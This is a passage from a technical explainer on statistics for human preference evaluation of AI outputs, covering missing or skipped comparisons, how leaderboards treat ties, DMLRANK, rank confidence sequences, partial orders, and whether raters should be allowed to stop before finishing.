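The key condition is doubtful if raters skip close comparisons, because the grader is probably right more often when the difference is clear. One remedy is to record how strong each preference is. Suppose raters record a clear win for A in 30% of all comparisons and a slight win in 20%, and the grader picks A in 90% of the clear wins and 65% of the slight ones. The other figures stay the same. The condition now has to hold only among raters with equally strong preferences. A's overall win rate is then between 0.70 and 0.84,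 which is less precise than 0.74 but more believable.

Observed data can't confirm the key condition, though they can sometimes rule it out. In the example with two outcomes, the grader would have to pick A in 30% to 80% of the unanswered comparisons. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong also let the condition fail by a limited amount. Among raters with the same preference, the odds of not answering may vary with the grader's pick, but only by up to a chosen factor from their average. A factor of 1.25 widens the estimate of 0.74 to a range of 0.69 to 0.78.

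### How well do the predictions work?

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which people had rated from 1 to 5. They prompted language models to play different customers and estimate how likely each customer was to leave a rating, then hid ratings based on those estimates. They used other prompts to have language models judge the conversations.

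The predictions narrowed the average range for the mean rating from 2.05 points to 0.23. The middle of the range was off by 0.06 points on average. This error was 26–49% smaller than the best competing method's for every pairing of the model that made the predictions with the model that simulated the missing ratings.

Yes-or-no questions about whether the customer's problem was solved gave the narrowest ranges, averaging 0.16 points. Prompts that asked for a neutral service audit gave ranges of 0.22 points, and prompts that imitated a specific customer gave ranges of 0.26. Prompts that imitate a customer may also pick up traits that affect whether the customer leaves a rating, which would violate the key condition. For AI outputs, this suggests asking the model whether an answer solves the user's problem instead of asking it to imitate a particular rater.

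These results are promising but don't show that the condition holds for human raters. Language models simulated the decisions to leave a rating, and 91% of the true ratings were 3 or 4. A statistical test rejected the condition in about a quarter of the combinations of prompts and models, compared with about 5% expected if it held. The violations seem small, since the chance of leaving a rating differed by less than 4.5 percentage points on average between conversations with the same rating but different predictions.

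Sampling error can make the constraints contradict one another, so the method allows small violations but penalizes them. In a separate simulation, upper limits from an ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, held 82% of the time instead of the intended 90%. Smaller subsamples brought the figure close to 90%.

A good shadow variable can be hard to find. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) re-examined 9,780 loan applications to a German bank, which observed repayment only for the applicants it accepted. An earlier study had used the time at the applicant's current address as a shadow variable because it had little effect on acceptance, but Bücker found that it hardly predicted repayment either. The credit bureau score was the best predictor of repayment, but it also strongly affected acceptance. Similarly, a confusing AI output may both lose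 comparisons and discourage raters from answering.

Bücker uses "weak" for a different problem, in which the shadow variable meets all the conditions but barely predicts the outcome. Suppose a grader picks A in 56% of comparisons when raters prefer A and 54% when they prefer B. A one-percentage-point error in how often it picks A among the unanswered comparisons would change the estimate of *m* by 50 points. With the earlier grader, the same error would change the estimate by only 2 points.

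### When does the conclusion fail?

An analyst can work out how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion, rather than defend the assumption itself. Suppose a developer will choose A only if it wins at least 65% of all comparisons. Setting 0.50 + 0.40*m* equal to 0.65 gives *m* = 0.375, so A falls short if it would win less than 37.5% of the unanswered comparisons. The table shows how far this limit is from each assumption.

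| Starting assumption | Departure | Conclusion can fail beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | distance of *m* from 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Missing at random | distance of *m* from 0.833 | 0.458 |
| Missing at random | factor in the odds of answering | 3.75 |
| AI grader, two outcomes | factor in the odds of not answering | about 1.47 |

*Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) calls such a limit a breakdown point, the largest departure at which a conclusion still holds. The idea goes back at least to a 1959 study of smoking and lung cancer by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues. Some conclusions are much more robust than others. In the example, A wins more than half of all comparisons unless every silent rater prefers B.

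The numbers in the table are on different scales, so a larger one doesn't mean a safer conclusion. *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework for Quantifying Confidence in Decisions* (2025) gives the example of an analyst who has incomplete data on children's lead exposure and must decide whether to intervene. The decision changed at a departure of about 0.4 under one description of the missing data and about 0.8 under another.

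A breakdown point is easier to judge when stated as a claim about behaviour. At *m* = 0.375, raters who prefer A are 2.7 times as likely to answer as those who prefer B (77% compared with 29%). A developer who knows the raters and the task may have a view on whether that is realistic. White, Carpenter and Horton (2017), in *A mean score method for sensitivity analysis*, recommend measures of departure that experts can understand and estimate. The developer could ask people familiar with the task how many of ten raters who did not answer would prefer A, ideally before those people see the results.

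An analyst could turn the experts' answers into a probability distribution for *m*, but more of the same data wouldn't normally correct a bad guess. *Bayesian sensitivity analysis for a missing data model* (2023) notes that the data typically can't identify the size of the departure.

A comparison of two groups depends on two unknown values. In the screen-position example, let $m_1$ be the share of unanswered comparisons that A would win when shown first, and $m_2$ the share when shown second. Showing A first helps it only if

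$$0.50+0.40\,m_1>0.40+0.55\,m_2$$

The conclusion fails once $m_2$ reaches 0.545 if $m_1$ is 0.5, or 0.618 if $m_1$ is 0.6. These combinations form a breakdown frontier. Here, a small difference between the two groups of silent raters is enough to reverse the apparent effect of position, even though A's lead over B is secure when A comes first.

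## How do model leaderboards treat ties and missing comparisons?

Leaderboards usually count a tie as half a win for each model and leave out any comparison that nobody voted on. Their published margins of error account for random variation in the votes they received, but not for how visitors who didn't vote would have chosen.

### From a vote to a score

On Arena, a visitor compares two anonymous outputs and can pick either one, call a tie or mark both as bad. There is no deadline for voting. According to Arena, the same two models keep answering follow-up prompts until the visitor votes, so an undecided visitor can ask more questions until one model seems better, or leave without voting.

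Some leaderboards exclude certain votes from their rankings. Arena lets visitors choose two named models and compare them side by side, but it uses those votes only for research. Image battles held in Agent Mode have counted towards Arena's image ranking only since 26 October 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. TTS Arena, which compares synthetic voices, has no skip button and counts only votes on prompts that it supplied.

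A software package called Arena-Rank then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes that qualify. When LMArena released the package, it said the new code reweights the data so that models with fewer battles are treated fairly. This helps when some models are drawn more often than others, but it can't account for conversations without a vote, because they have no row in the data to reweight.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* argues that anyone can audit the ranking because the code is open and Arena releases a fraction of its data. Auditors can check how votes become scores, but they can't tell from the released votes how many visitors read two outputs and left without voting.

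### What is a tie worth?

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so whoever builds the leaderboard has to choose a value for one. Neither Arena's FAQ nor the Arena-Rank announcement gives a value for a tie or a "both bad" vote. The announcement's sample code passes the package a whole public dataset, including ties and "both bad" votes, and readers have to check the package's code to see how it handles them. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) quotes an older Chatbot Arena notebook that put both kinds of vote in a single table of ties.

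The choice matters. In a constructed example, models A and B meet 100 times. A wins 40 votes, B wins 20, 20 are ties and 20 are "both bad". On the older notebook's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

| Treatment | A's share | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ties and "both bad" are half a win each | 60% | 70 |
| Ties are half a win, "both bad" left out | 62.5% | 89 |
| Both left out | 66.7% | 120 |
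| Ties are half a win, "both bad" is a loss for A | 50% | 0 |
| Ties are half a win, "both bad" is a loss for B | 70% | 147 |

The last two rows can come from the same file if that file codes "both bad" as a loss, as the recoded votes from Stanford AIMS Lab do. The loss counts against whichever model the number describes.

How a leaderboard scores ties can also change its ranking. Suppose A and B have each met C 100 times. A has 50 wins, 20 losses and 30 ties, while B has 62 wins, 30 losses and 8 ties. B leads 66% to 65% if ties count as half a win, but A leads 71% to 67% if ties are dropped. This could happen if A received easier prompts, which draw more ties. Statistical models that treat a tie as a separate outcome avoid a preset value for ties but require an assumption about when ties occur.

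### From scores to ranks

Each score comes with a confidence interval. Arena sorts the models by score to give each a unique "raw rank", then uses the intervals to give each a "rank spread". A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval is above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Here is a made-up case:

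| Model | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1490–1510 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1480–1500 | 2 | 1–3 |
| C | 1470–1488 | 3 | 2–3 |
| D | 1440–1460 | 4 | 4 |

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. This rule ties A and C because either could be second. But A's whole interval is above C's, so they can't both be second, and the data support ranking A ahead. Comparing the intervals directly works better here than comparing the rank spreads.

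Missing votes widen the intervals, but the calculation assumes those votes would have looked like the recorded ones.

### DMLRANK and uneven comparisons

A more flexible method is DMLRANK, which Dennis Frauen and colleagues propose in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*. It starts from the chance of each possible vote when two models answer a given prompt. Ties can be a separate kind of vote, and so can "both bad". The analyst then chooses a formula *F* that turns these chances into ranking scores, and averages the result over all prompts:

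$$\theta=E[F(\mu(X))]$$

Here *X* is a prompt and μ(*X*) contains the chances for every pair of models. One choice of *F* gives each model's average win rate against the others. Another gives the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit the chances, and a third gives scores from Rank Centrality, the random-walk method from the PIRATE simulations. Any value placed on a tie is part of *F*, where readers can see it.

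A machine-learning model has to predict the chances, because each prompt has votes for very few pairs. Simply putting the predictions into *F* would carry their errors into the ranking. DMLRANK therefore adds a correction based on the recorded votes:

$$\hat\theta=\text{average over prompts of }\left[F(\hat\mu)+\sum_{\text{recorded votes}}\frac{J\,(y-\hat\mu)}{\hat\pi}\right]$$

For each recorded vote, $y-\hat\mu$ is the vote minus its predicted value, and *J* measures how strongly that pair affects the final score. The selection probability, $\hat\pi$, is the estimated chance of having a vote on that pair for that prompt. Dividing by $\hat\pi$ is inverse probability weighting, the method used in the wine study.

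In a hypothetical example, half of all prompts are about coding and half are ordinary chat. Voters compare models A and B on 40% of the coding prompts and 10% of the chat prompts. A wins 80% of the coding votes and 50% of the chat votes, so its average win rate over all prompts is 65%. But a simple count of the votes gives 74%, because four-fifths of them are on coding prompts.

Suppose the machine-learning model predicts 74% for every prompt. The votes are 6 points above this on coding and 24 points below it on chat. Dividing by the selection probabilities gives the two kinds of prompt equal weight, so the correction is (6 − 24)/2 = −9 points. The estimate becomes 65%, which is correct even though the predictions were poor.

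An AI judge's output can be one of the inputs to the prediction. A good judge makes the estimate more precise, and the model can learn to give a bad judge's output no weight. DMLRANK trains the model on some of the prompts and uses it to make predictions for the rest, so the model never makes predictions for prompts it was trained on.

The table shows results from simulations with 1,000 prompts, repeated 100 times. Coverage is how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true scores. Errors are comparable only within a row.

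| Ranking score | Error, predictions alone | Error, corrected | Coverage, predictions alone | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 0.38 | 0.15 | 17% | 94% |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.62 | 0.25 | 9% | 90% |
| Rank Centrality | 0.52 | 0.27 | 12% | 91% |

The correction cut the error by roughly half or more in most of these tests and made the intervals believable. The Bradley-Terry intervals stayed a little too narrow, with coverage of 85% at 2,000 prompts and 90% at 3,000. In another simulation, a version that assumed the Bradley-Terry model did best when that assumption was true, but the flexible version did better when it was false.

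DMLRANK can also choose which comparisons to collect on a limited budget. It favours pairs on which people disagree and pairs that affect the ranking most, and it avoids expensive ones. This lowered the error by 4% to 15% compared with choosing pairs at random, but the margins of error overlapped for all three scores.

The paper also applies DMLRANK to 32,980 Chatbot Arena prompts and 20 models. The resulting rankings were similar to one published earlier, and the Bradley-Terry ranking differed from it most. Nobody knows the true order of those models, so this test shows that the method gives sensible results on real votes, but not that it improves on the earlier ranking.

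### When raters decline close calls

DMLRANK requires every pair of models to have some chance of a vote on every kind of prompt, a condition called positivity. In the Chatbot Arena data, 20 models form 190 pairs. With one vote per prompt, a typical pair has about a 1 in 190 chance of being compared, so its vote gets a weight of about 190. Rarer pairs get even larger weights, and a few odd votes can change the ranking. The DMLRANK paper suggests capping the weights. This makes the estimate steadier but can bring back some bias.

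DMLRANK also assumes that votes are missing at random, meaning that whether a vote exists is unrelated to what the vote would be, among comparisons of the same two models on prompts with the same recorded features.

A rater who declines close calls breaks this assumption. In the earlier example with a score gap and a threshold of 1, A would win 73.1% of the time if everybody voted, but it wins 80.7% of the recorded votes. Of the raters who prefer A, 68% vote, compared with 44% of those who prefer B. DMLRANK uses only the combined rate of 62%, so it gives every vote the same weight and A's share stays at 80.7%.

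The correction can make an accurate prediction worse. Suppose the model predicted the true figure of 73.1%. The recorded votes would still be 7.6 points higher, and DMLRANK would correct for this difference as if it were prediction error, raising the estimate to 80.7%. Collecting more votes would narrow the interval around 80.7% but wouldn't remove the error.

Recording more about each prompt helps if some prompts produce more close calls than others. It doesn't solve the problem, because two raters can read the same outputs and only one may find the choice close. The budget rule could make the problem worse, since the pairs raters disagree on most are often the ones they find hardest to judge.

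The paper acknowledges that debiasing can't remove this kind of bias and suggests bounding the ranking scores as a next step. An arena could calculate such bounds only if it also recorded the comparisons that visitors did not vote on.

### When the analyst stops collecting data

An analyst may also watch the standings and end an evaluation as soon as one model seems clearly ahead. This decision depends only on results already recorded, so the uncollected results are missing at random, and the formula for fitting the scores doesn't have to change.

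The usual margins of error have to change when analysts check results repeatedly. A 95% interval is designed for one look at a sample whose size was fixed in advance. Each extra look is another chance for a lucky streak to seem decisive, so an analyst who stops at the first decisive result will often stop during such a streak. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 questions, with 200 looks at the results. Two standard methods wrongly declared some model better than another in 30% and 51% of runs, compared with less than 4% for a single planned look.

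Their alternative gives each model a set of possible ranks that is valid at every look. It works like a bet:

1. For each pair of models, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets a fixed fraction of it on A outscoring B on the next question. With a fraction of one quarter, the money grows by 25% if only A is right, shrinks by 25% if only B is right, and otherwise stays the same.
2. If A is no better than B, the gambler can't expect to make money. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, however long the betting lasts. A large sum is therefore evidence that A is better. The method averages over five sizes of bet, because the best size depends on the unknown gap between the models.
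3. The method lists every possible order of the models, including ties. For each order, it averages the money won on bets that should not pay if that order is true, and discards the order if the average reaches 20.
4. It reports only what all the remaining orders agree on.

The true order has at least a 95% chance of never being ruled out, so the analyst can check the results after every question and stop for any reason. In the simulation with six equal models, this method produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs. It also lets an analyst drop individual models early. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, identifying the top three of 395 models took 6.2% of the full evaluation.

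These guarantees apply to benchmarks in which every remaining model has a score on every question. Arena votes don't provide such scores, and Khosravi and Huo point to a separate method by Gu and colleagues for pairwise battles.

No method of this kind can correct for raters selectively leaving comparisons unanswered, because the gambler bets only on recorded votes. In the earlier example, the fluent output A won 55% of the answered comparisons against the technical output B, but would have won only 41% if everyone had answered. A gambler who bets a tenth of their money on A each time would typically reach 20 units after about 600 recorded votes. The conclusion that A wins most recorded votes would be correct, and valid whenever the analyst chose to stop, even though most raters would prefer B.

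### How many votes does it take to change the leader?

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast way to find the votes that most affect a Bradley-Terry ranking. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or 3 in every 100,000, was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena.

For example, if A beats B 50,001 times and loses 49,999 times, deleting three of A's wins puts B ahead. Deleting three votes at random would do so only about one time in eight. The search's result shows that the top two models were so close that their order meant little. Because the search looks for the worst case, the result doesn't show that ordinary data loss would change the leader, or that the deleted votes were mistakes.

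Visitors who leave without voting could also easily reverse a lead this small, even if almost everyone votes. In the example, three extra votes for B would change the leader, just as three fewer for A would.

Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller set of prepared questions, were much harder to change. The paper suggests this is because the benchmark uses expert raters and carefully designed prompts. Large differences between its models could be another reason. Rankings based on AI judges were about as fragile overall as those based on human votes.

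A second test, by Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, looks much more reassuring. They ranked models using AI judges and a Bradley-Terry model that gives more weight to reliable judges. They first counted ties as half a win, then removed them and refitted the model. The order didn't change on MT-bench, Chatbot Arena or UltraFeedback. On a fourth dataset, with 45 models and 36,000 comparisons, two pairs of neighbours swapped places. The scores within each pair had differed by only 0.001, while their confidence intervals were more than 0.1 wide, so their original order was close to arbitrary.

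The average interval on that dataset grew from 0.185 to 0.195, as it would if about a tenth of the comparisons were lost. This suggests that the AI judges called far fewer ties than the human voters in the arena datasets described earlier, where roughly 30–40% of votes were ties. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much ties matter in human votes.

Removing ties seldom changes which model is ahead, because a tie pulls both models equally towards the middle. Missing votes, however, can disadvantage one model, as when raters hesitate to choose the technical output. Xu and colleagues compared two rankings that both lacked the comparisons judges had not made, so the agreement between the rankings can't show how those comparisons would have affected them.

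### Publishing a partial order

A leaderboard can publish a partial order, which ranks some pairs of models and leaves others unranked, instead of giving every model its own place. Rank spreads are a step toward this, but they can hide a comparison that the data support, as in the example of A and C above.

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, calculate an interval for the difference between each pair of models. If the whole interval is above zero, one model ranks ahead of the other. If it includes zero, their order is undecided. They also let the ranking vary with the prompt. With about 55,000 human comparisons and five models, the range of possible ranks for both GPT-4-1106 and Vicuna-7b was narrow for short prompts and wider for long ones. A leaderboard could therefore rank two models on short prompts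 and leave their order undecided on long ones.

Khosravi and Huo group models into tiers. A model is in tier 3, for example, if the longest chain of proven comparisons above it contains two models, so its true rank is third or worse. Halfway through MMLU, their method had settled half of the pairs among the top 20 models and divided them into about three tiers. It had settled almost no pairs halfway through ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and nearly all 20 models were still in the first tier.

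Both methods leave a pair open because of sampling error, so enough votes will eventually settle any real difference. *Selective preference aggregation* leaves a pair open because people disagree. It ranks one model above another only if a chosen share of raters, such as 80%, support that order. In a constructed example, raters compare three models:

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | No answer |
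|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| A and C | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| B and C | 81% | 9% | 10% |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank them A, B, C. With enough votes, so would a method that accounts only for sampling error, since A wins 56% of the answered comparisons with B. The 80% rule puts A and B above C but leaves A and B unordered. The missing answers could not change this result. Even if every rater who didn't answer preferred C, at least 81% of all raters would still put A above C, and the same is true of B. Nor could the missing answers give A or B 80% support against the other.

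Lowering the requirement to a simple majority wouldn't settle the ranking of A and B either, because A's support could be between 48% and 63%, depending on how the silent raters would have voted. A partial order built this way accounts for missing votes as well as disagreement, if the leaderboard records how many raters gave no answer.

The main argument for partial orders is that people act on rankings. Avelar Menendez and colleagues warn that a company may switch models over a difference that is only noise. If a leaderboard left the top two models unordered, the company could choose between them by price or speed. Selective aggregation also shows that a large minority, 37%, prefer B, which a single list would hide.

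However, a person who has to pick one model today still needs a best guess, and the highest score provides one. The 80% rule is also a matter of judgment. At 85%, B and C would become unordered too, and a very strict rule could leave no models ordered at all. Readers may also take "unordered" to mean "equally good" when it often means "not yet known". In Khosravi and Huo's system, the first tier includes any model that no other has yet beaten with certainty, so a newcomer with almost no results appears beside the leaders. Showing its range of possible ranks, which might be 1 to 20, would make the difference clear.

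## Should raters be made to finish, or allowed to stop?

It is usually better to let raters stop, as long as the developer asks a random sample of them to finish. Making everyone finish leaves no gaps, but some of the extra answers are guesses. If everyone can stop and no one is asked to finish, the developer can't tell from the data what the raters who stopped would have preferred.

### Four ways to spend an hour

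In a hypothetical example, a rater takes four minutes to read four outputs and one minute to make each choice. A full ranking requires three choices. When raters may stop, half stop after two choices and the rest finish. Giving a reason for stopping takes 15 seconds. As before, the table's unit of information is one separate comparison of equally good outputs.

| Design | Rankings per hour | Information per hour | Noise | Assumption needed |
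|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced full ranking | 8.6 | 26.4 to 32.9 | guesses in the lowest ranks | forced answers reflect preferences |
| Fixed top 2 | 10 | 28.3 | few guesses | the model can infer the lower ranks |
| Free stopping | 9.2 | 30.8 | few guesses | stopping is ignorable |
| Free stopping with a reason | 9.1 | 30.2 | few guesses, some careless reasons | the stated reasons are accurate |

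The forced ranking gives the most information if raters make every choice carefully, and the least if the half who wanted to stop choose randomly between the last two outputs. Those guesses cut the information from the last choice to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. They also bias the scores if the analyst doesn't allow for them, because a true gap of 1 between the last two outputs would be estimated as 0.47.

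The comparison also depends on how long hard choices take. If the last choice took two minutes instead of one, even a careful full ranking would be worth only 28.8 comparisons an hour, about the same as a top-2 ranking. Extra questions can also add a lot of time. In the listening tests for *SAM Audio* (2025), a model that isolates sounds in recordings, rating two clips side by side took about two minutes, while choosing between them took one minute. Raters should therefore be able to give a reason for stopping with one click.

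### How reliable are weak preferences?

Forcing raters to state more weak preferences adds little if they often reverse them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) ran a small test of whether they do. Its participants used a five-point scale to compare chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal memories. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

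| First answer | Chose the same side again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Both | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The 58.6% rate understates how reliable each answer is. If both answers are equally noisy readings of one lasting preference, each matches that preference about 71% of the time, since 0.71² + 0.29² is about 0.59. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which would not count as choosing the same side. With so few people, the 15-point difference between weak and strong preferences could be due to chance.

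The researchers then tested their reward model only on the "much better" judgments, 291 of the 821 that had passed quality checks. The model's 72.8% accuracy therefore applies only to clear preferences. Dropping weak preferences afterwards removes close comparisons, just as letting unsure raters stop does.

Larger datasets also suggest that close comparisons are hard. On Chatbot Arena, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% among pairs of models with many votes, and ties were more common when the two models were closer (a correlation of −0.575). The earlier analysis of individual votes found that similar ratings hardly predicted a draw. Both results can be true, because averaging hundreds of votes per pair removes most of the variation between prompts, so a weak pattern in single votes can look strong in the averages. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*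 (2026), raters also agreed more when comparing three clearly different systems than when comparing six, several of which were similar.

### Learning the strength of a preference

A developer can keep weak preferences in the data and train the reward model to give them smaller score gaps. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) does this with signals such as how quickly a rater answered or how many raters agreed. A quick answer often means a clear preference, but some raters are slow even when their preference is clear, so ResponseRank compares times only within a group, such as one rater's answers.

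1. It sorts the comparisons into groups in which the signal should mean roughly the same thing.
2. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from the strongest apparent preference to the weakest.
3. It adds an imaginary comparison with a score gap of zero at the bottom.
4. It trains the reward model so that the gaps between winners and losers fit this ranking under Plackett-Luce.

For instance, a rater might choose A over B in 5 seconds and C over D in 20. If the reward model gives these pairs gaps of $s_{AB}$ and $s_{CD}$, the probability of the ranking is

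$$\frac{e^{s_{AB}}}{e^{s_{AB}}+e^{s_{CD}}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_{CD}}}{e^{s_{CD}}+1}$$

This is 0.49 when the gap is 2 for the quick choice and 1 for the slow one, and 0.22 when the gaps are swapped, so training favours a larger gap for the quick choice. The 1 in each denominator comes from the imaginary comparison, which pushes every winner above its loser. When a group has only one comparison, the formula becomes ordinary Bradley-Terry, so the method can also use comparisons that have no signal.

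On artificial data with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry with 61–83% as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested it on human preferences from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of outputs, and the results depended on the signal used. Using agreement among the four raters raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. Using raters' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and response time worked poorly.

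ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's RewardBench score with about 30% fewer pairs when it used rater agreement as the signal. But each pair needed four judgments, so this does not amount to a 30% saving in rater time over ordinary data collection. Response time takes no extra effort to record, but it failed as a signal, possibly because raters also answered other questions about each pair, which obscured how long the choice took. A cleaner test would time the choice alone. ResponseRank also discards ties, though Kaufmann and colleagues suggest using them as signs of a small difference.

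### Experiments with an "unsure" option

The most direct comparison used a task with a known right answer. In *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* (2023), Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues showed people two images of black dots for five seconds and asked which had more. One image had 300 dots and the other 302 to 340. Each person answered 40 questions with a "not sure" button and 40 without it. The table combines results from all 20 difficulty levels for the 235 people who passed the quality checks.

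| Answer | Had to choose | Could say "not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 71.7% | 65.3% |
| Wrong | 28.3% | 24.7% |
| Not sure | – | 10.0% |

Jenadeleh and colleagues counted each "not sure" answer as half right and half wrong. By their measures, the data collected with the "not sure" button then fitted a standard model better and followed the true dot counts more closely than the data collected without it. Median mental demand fell from 77.5 to 75 out of 100, while overall workload was unchanged.

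People who were unsure probably still did better than chance. Without the button, correct answers rose by 6.5 points and wrong answers by 3.5. If the button didn't affect their other answers, people were right about 65% of the time when they had to answer despite being unsure, with a margin of error of at least 13 points. This gives some reason to doubt Liu and colleagues' assumption that raters who would call a tie pick a side at random.

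The "not sure" button also didn't stop most of the guessing. When the images had 300 and 302 dots, only 14% of answers were "not sure", and people who chose an image were right 52.5% of the time. Letting raters stop therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining answers are careful.

An experiment with real goods gives some evidence that forcing people to choose makes them less consistent. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) required some people to choose and let others pay a small cost to defer. According to their *Supplement to "Choice, deferral, and consistency"*, 72% of the people who could defer never contradicted an earlier choice, compared with 56% of those who had to choose. Part of this difference may arise because people who defer make fewer choices that could conflict.

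*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) uses simulations to test what a model could learn from raters' indecision. The simulated raters weighed five features and sometimes felt torn between them. When forced to choose, they tossed a coin, followed their top priority or favoured people like themselves. The model's later decisions then lost only 0.5–2.6% of the available value on average, but 17–39% in the worst cases.

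Using undecided answers gave much more accurate estimates than dropping them. With a moderate amount of indecision and 100 questions, the total error in the estimated feature weights, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.34 when the model ignored undecided answers and 0.014 when it used them. Forced answers gave an error of 0.16 even when they followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. An undecided answer is informative here because it shows that the considerations on each side nearly balance, or that neither matters much.

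Recording which of these two reasons applied made almost no difference. But no simulated rater stopped out of tiredness or lack of knowledge, the cases where a stated reason should help most. The simulated raters also reported indecision accurately, and the algorithm chose questions to suit its model. Flanigan and Si warn that real people may avoid effort by overusing the option.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared ways of judging the look of images. Individual raters called ties in 0% to 25.7% of comparisons, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group. They may have been less careful, or better at recognising near-ties. *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality* (1997) found that people who had to choose between uncompressed and compressed images picked the uncompressed ones 66.8% of the time. A rating scale was much less able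 to detect this difference.

AI labellers may also benefit from being allowed to call ties. *When Labelers Stay Silent*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that small models with this option produced better training data than larger models or human experts who had to pick a winner, as long as the training method made proper use of the ties.

### Asking some raters to finish anyway

A follow-up with a random sample can show whether stopping is ignorable. In the earlier example, 70% of raters split evenly between C and D and the other 30% stopped, leaving C's overall share between 35% and 65%. With 1,000 raters, all of whom put A first and B second, 300 stop.

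The developer then picks 100 of the 300 at random and asks them to choose between C and D. Thirty choose C, so the estimate for all raters is

$$0.35+0.30\times0.30=0.44$$

with a margin of error of about 4 points. Ignorable stopping would have predicted about 50 choices for C among the 100, so it looks clearly wrong here. When training a reward model, each follow-up answer should count three times, because it stands for three raters who stopped. The developer sets this probability, so there is no need to estimate it, as DMLRANK often must.

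The follow-up helps even if it is incomplete. If 20 of the 100 still refuse to choose, the range for all raters is 6 points wide instead of 30, before allowing for sampling error.

Guesses are a bigger problem. If half of the 100 guessed at random, only 10% of the raters who stopped really prefer C, and the overall share is 38%. If all of them guessed at random, about 50 would choose C, which is the number expected if stopping is ignorable. Random guessing can therefore hide a difference, but it can create one only by chance. Guesses that favour the output on the left can also create one, so the developer should shuffle the positions. Repeating some of the follow-up questions later would help show how much the raters guessed.

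*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) used a similar rule in an experiment on choices between lotteries. The researchers told participants that one of 75 decisions would be drawn at random, and that anyone who had put it off would have to make it then. This warning discourages people from stopping out of laziness. But it may also change who stops, so a developer who wants to know how raters ordinarily stop should ask them to finish without having warned them beforehand.

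### Setting the length at random

The developer can also randomly assign how many outputs each rater must rank. Suppose 500 raters must rank two outputs, 500 must rank all four, and 500 may stop when they like. If 220 of the raters who must rank all four put C above D, the developer can estimate that 44% of all raters would do so. This estimate doesn't depend on why people stop, because the raters who had to finish were chosen at random.

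Comparing the groups then tests the stopping assumption. In the free group, 350 raters finish and split evenly, so 35% of the whole group is recorded as preferring C. The 30% who stop must account for the 9-point gap between this figure and the other group's, so 9/30, or 30%, of them prefer C. The margin of error on this estimate is about 20 points, compared with 9 points for the 100 follow-up answers, because the calculation divides the difference between the two groups by the small share who stop.

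Random lengths also show whether forcing raters to continue changes their top choices. If it doesn't, raters who must rank four outputs should put A first and B second as often as raters who must rank only two. If 500 of 500 do so in the shorter task but only 450 of 500 in the longer one, the demand for a full ranking has made people hurry or choose differently from the start. A follow-up can't affect the top choices this way if raters don't expect it.

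As with a follow-up, stopping could still look ignorable if raters guess at random in the last places. No published study of AI outputs appears to have randomised ranking length in this way. For most projects, a follow-up is the cheaper place to start, along with a small group of raters who must finish, to check whether forcing them changes their top choices.

### Choosing which lists to show

Rater time also goes further when the lists themselves are informative. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, propose a method called Dope that decides how often to show each list before any rater answers. It assumes that an output's score is a weighted sum of known features. If $\pi_i$ is the share of questions that use list *i*, Dope chooses the shares that maximise

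$$\log\det\left(\sum_i\pi_i A_iA_i^{\top}\right)$$

The columns of $A_i$ are the differences in features between each pair of outputs in the list. The determinant is larger when the questions cover every feature well, and a larger determinant means less overall uncertainty about the weights.

For example, a study might have ten lists of two outputs each. In nine lists the outputs differ only in length, and in the tenth they differ only in accuracy. Choosing lists at random puts 90% of the questions on length, and the determinant is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The best plan uses the accuracy list half the time, which raises the determinant to 0.25. The variance of the estimated weight for accuracy falls to a fifth of what it was, while the variance for length rises by 80%.

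Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, for direct ratings of each output, these shares also minimise the largest uncertainty across all the lists. For rankings, they use an approximation, because the exact solution depends on the weights that the rankings are meant to estimate. The plan never needs more than *d*(*d* + 1)/2 different lists for *d* features, which is 666 for 36 features.
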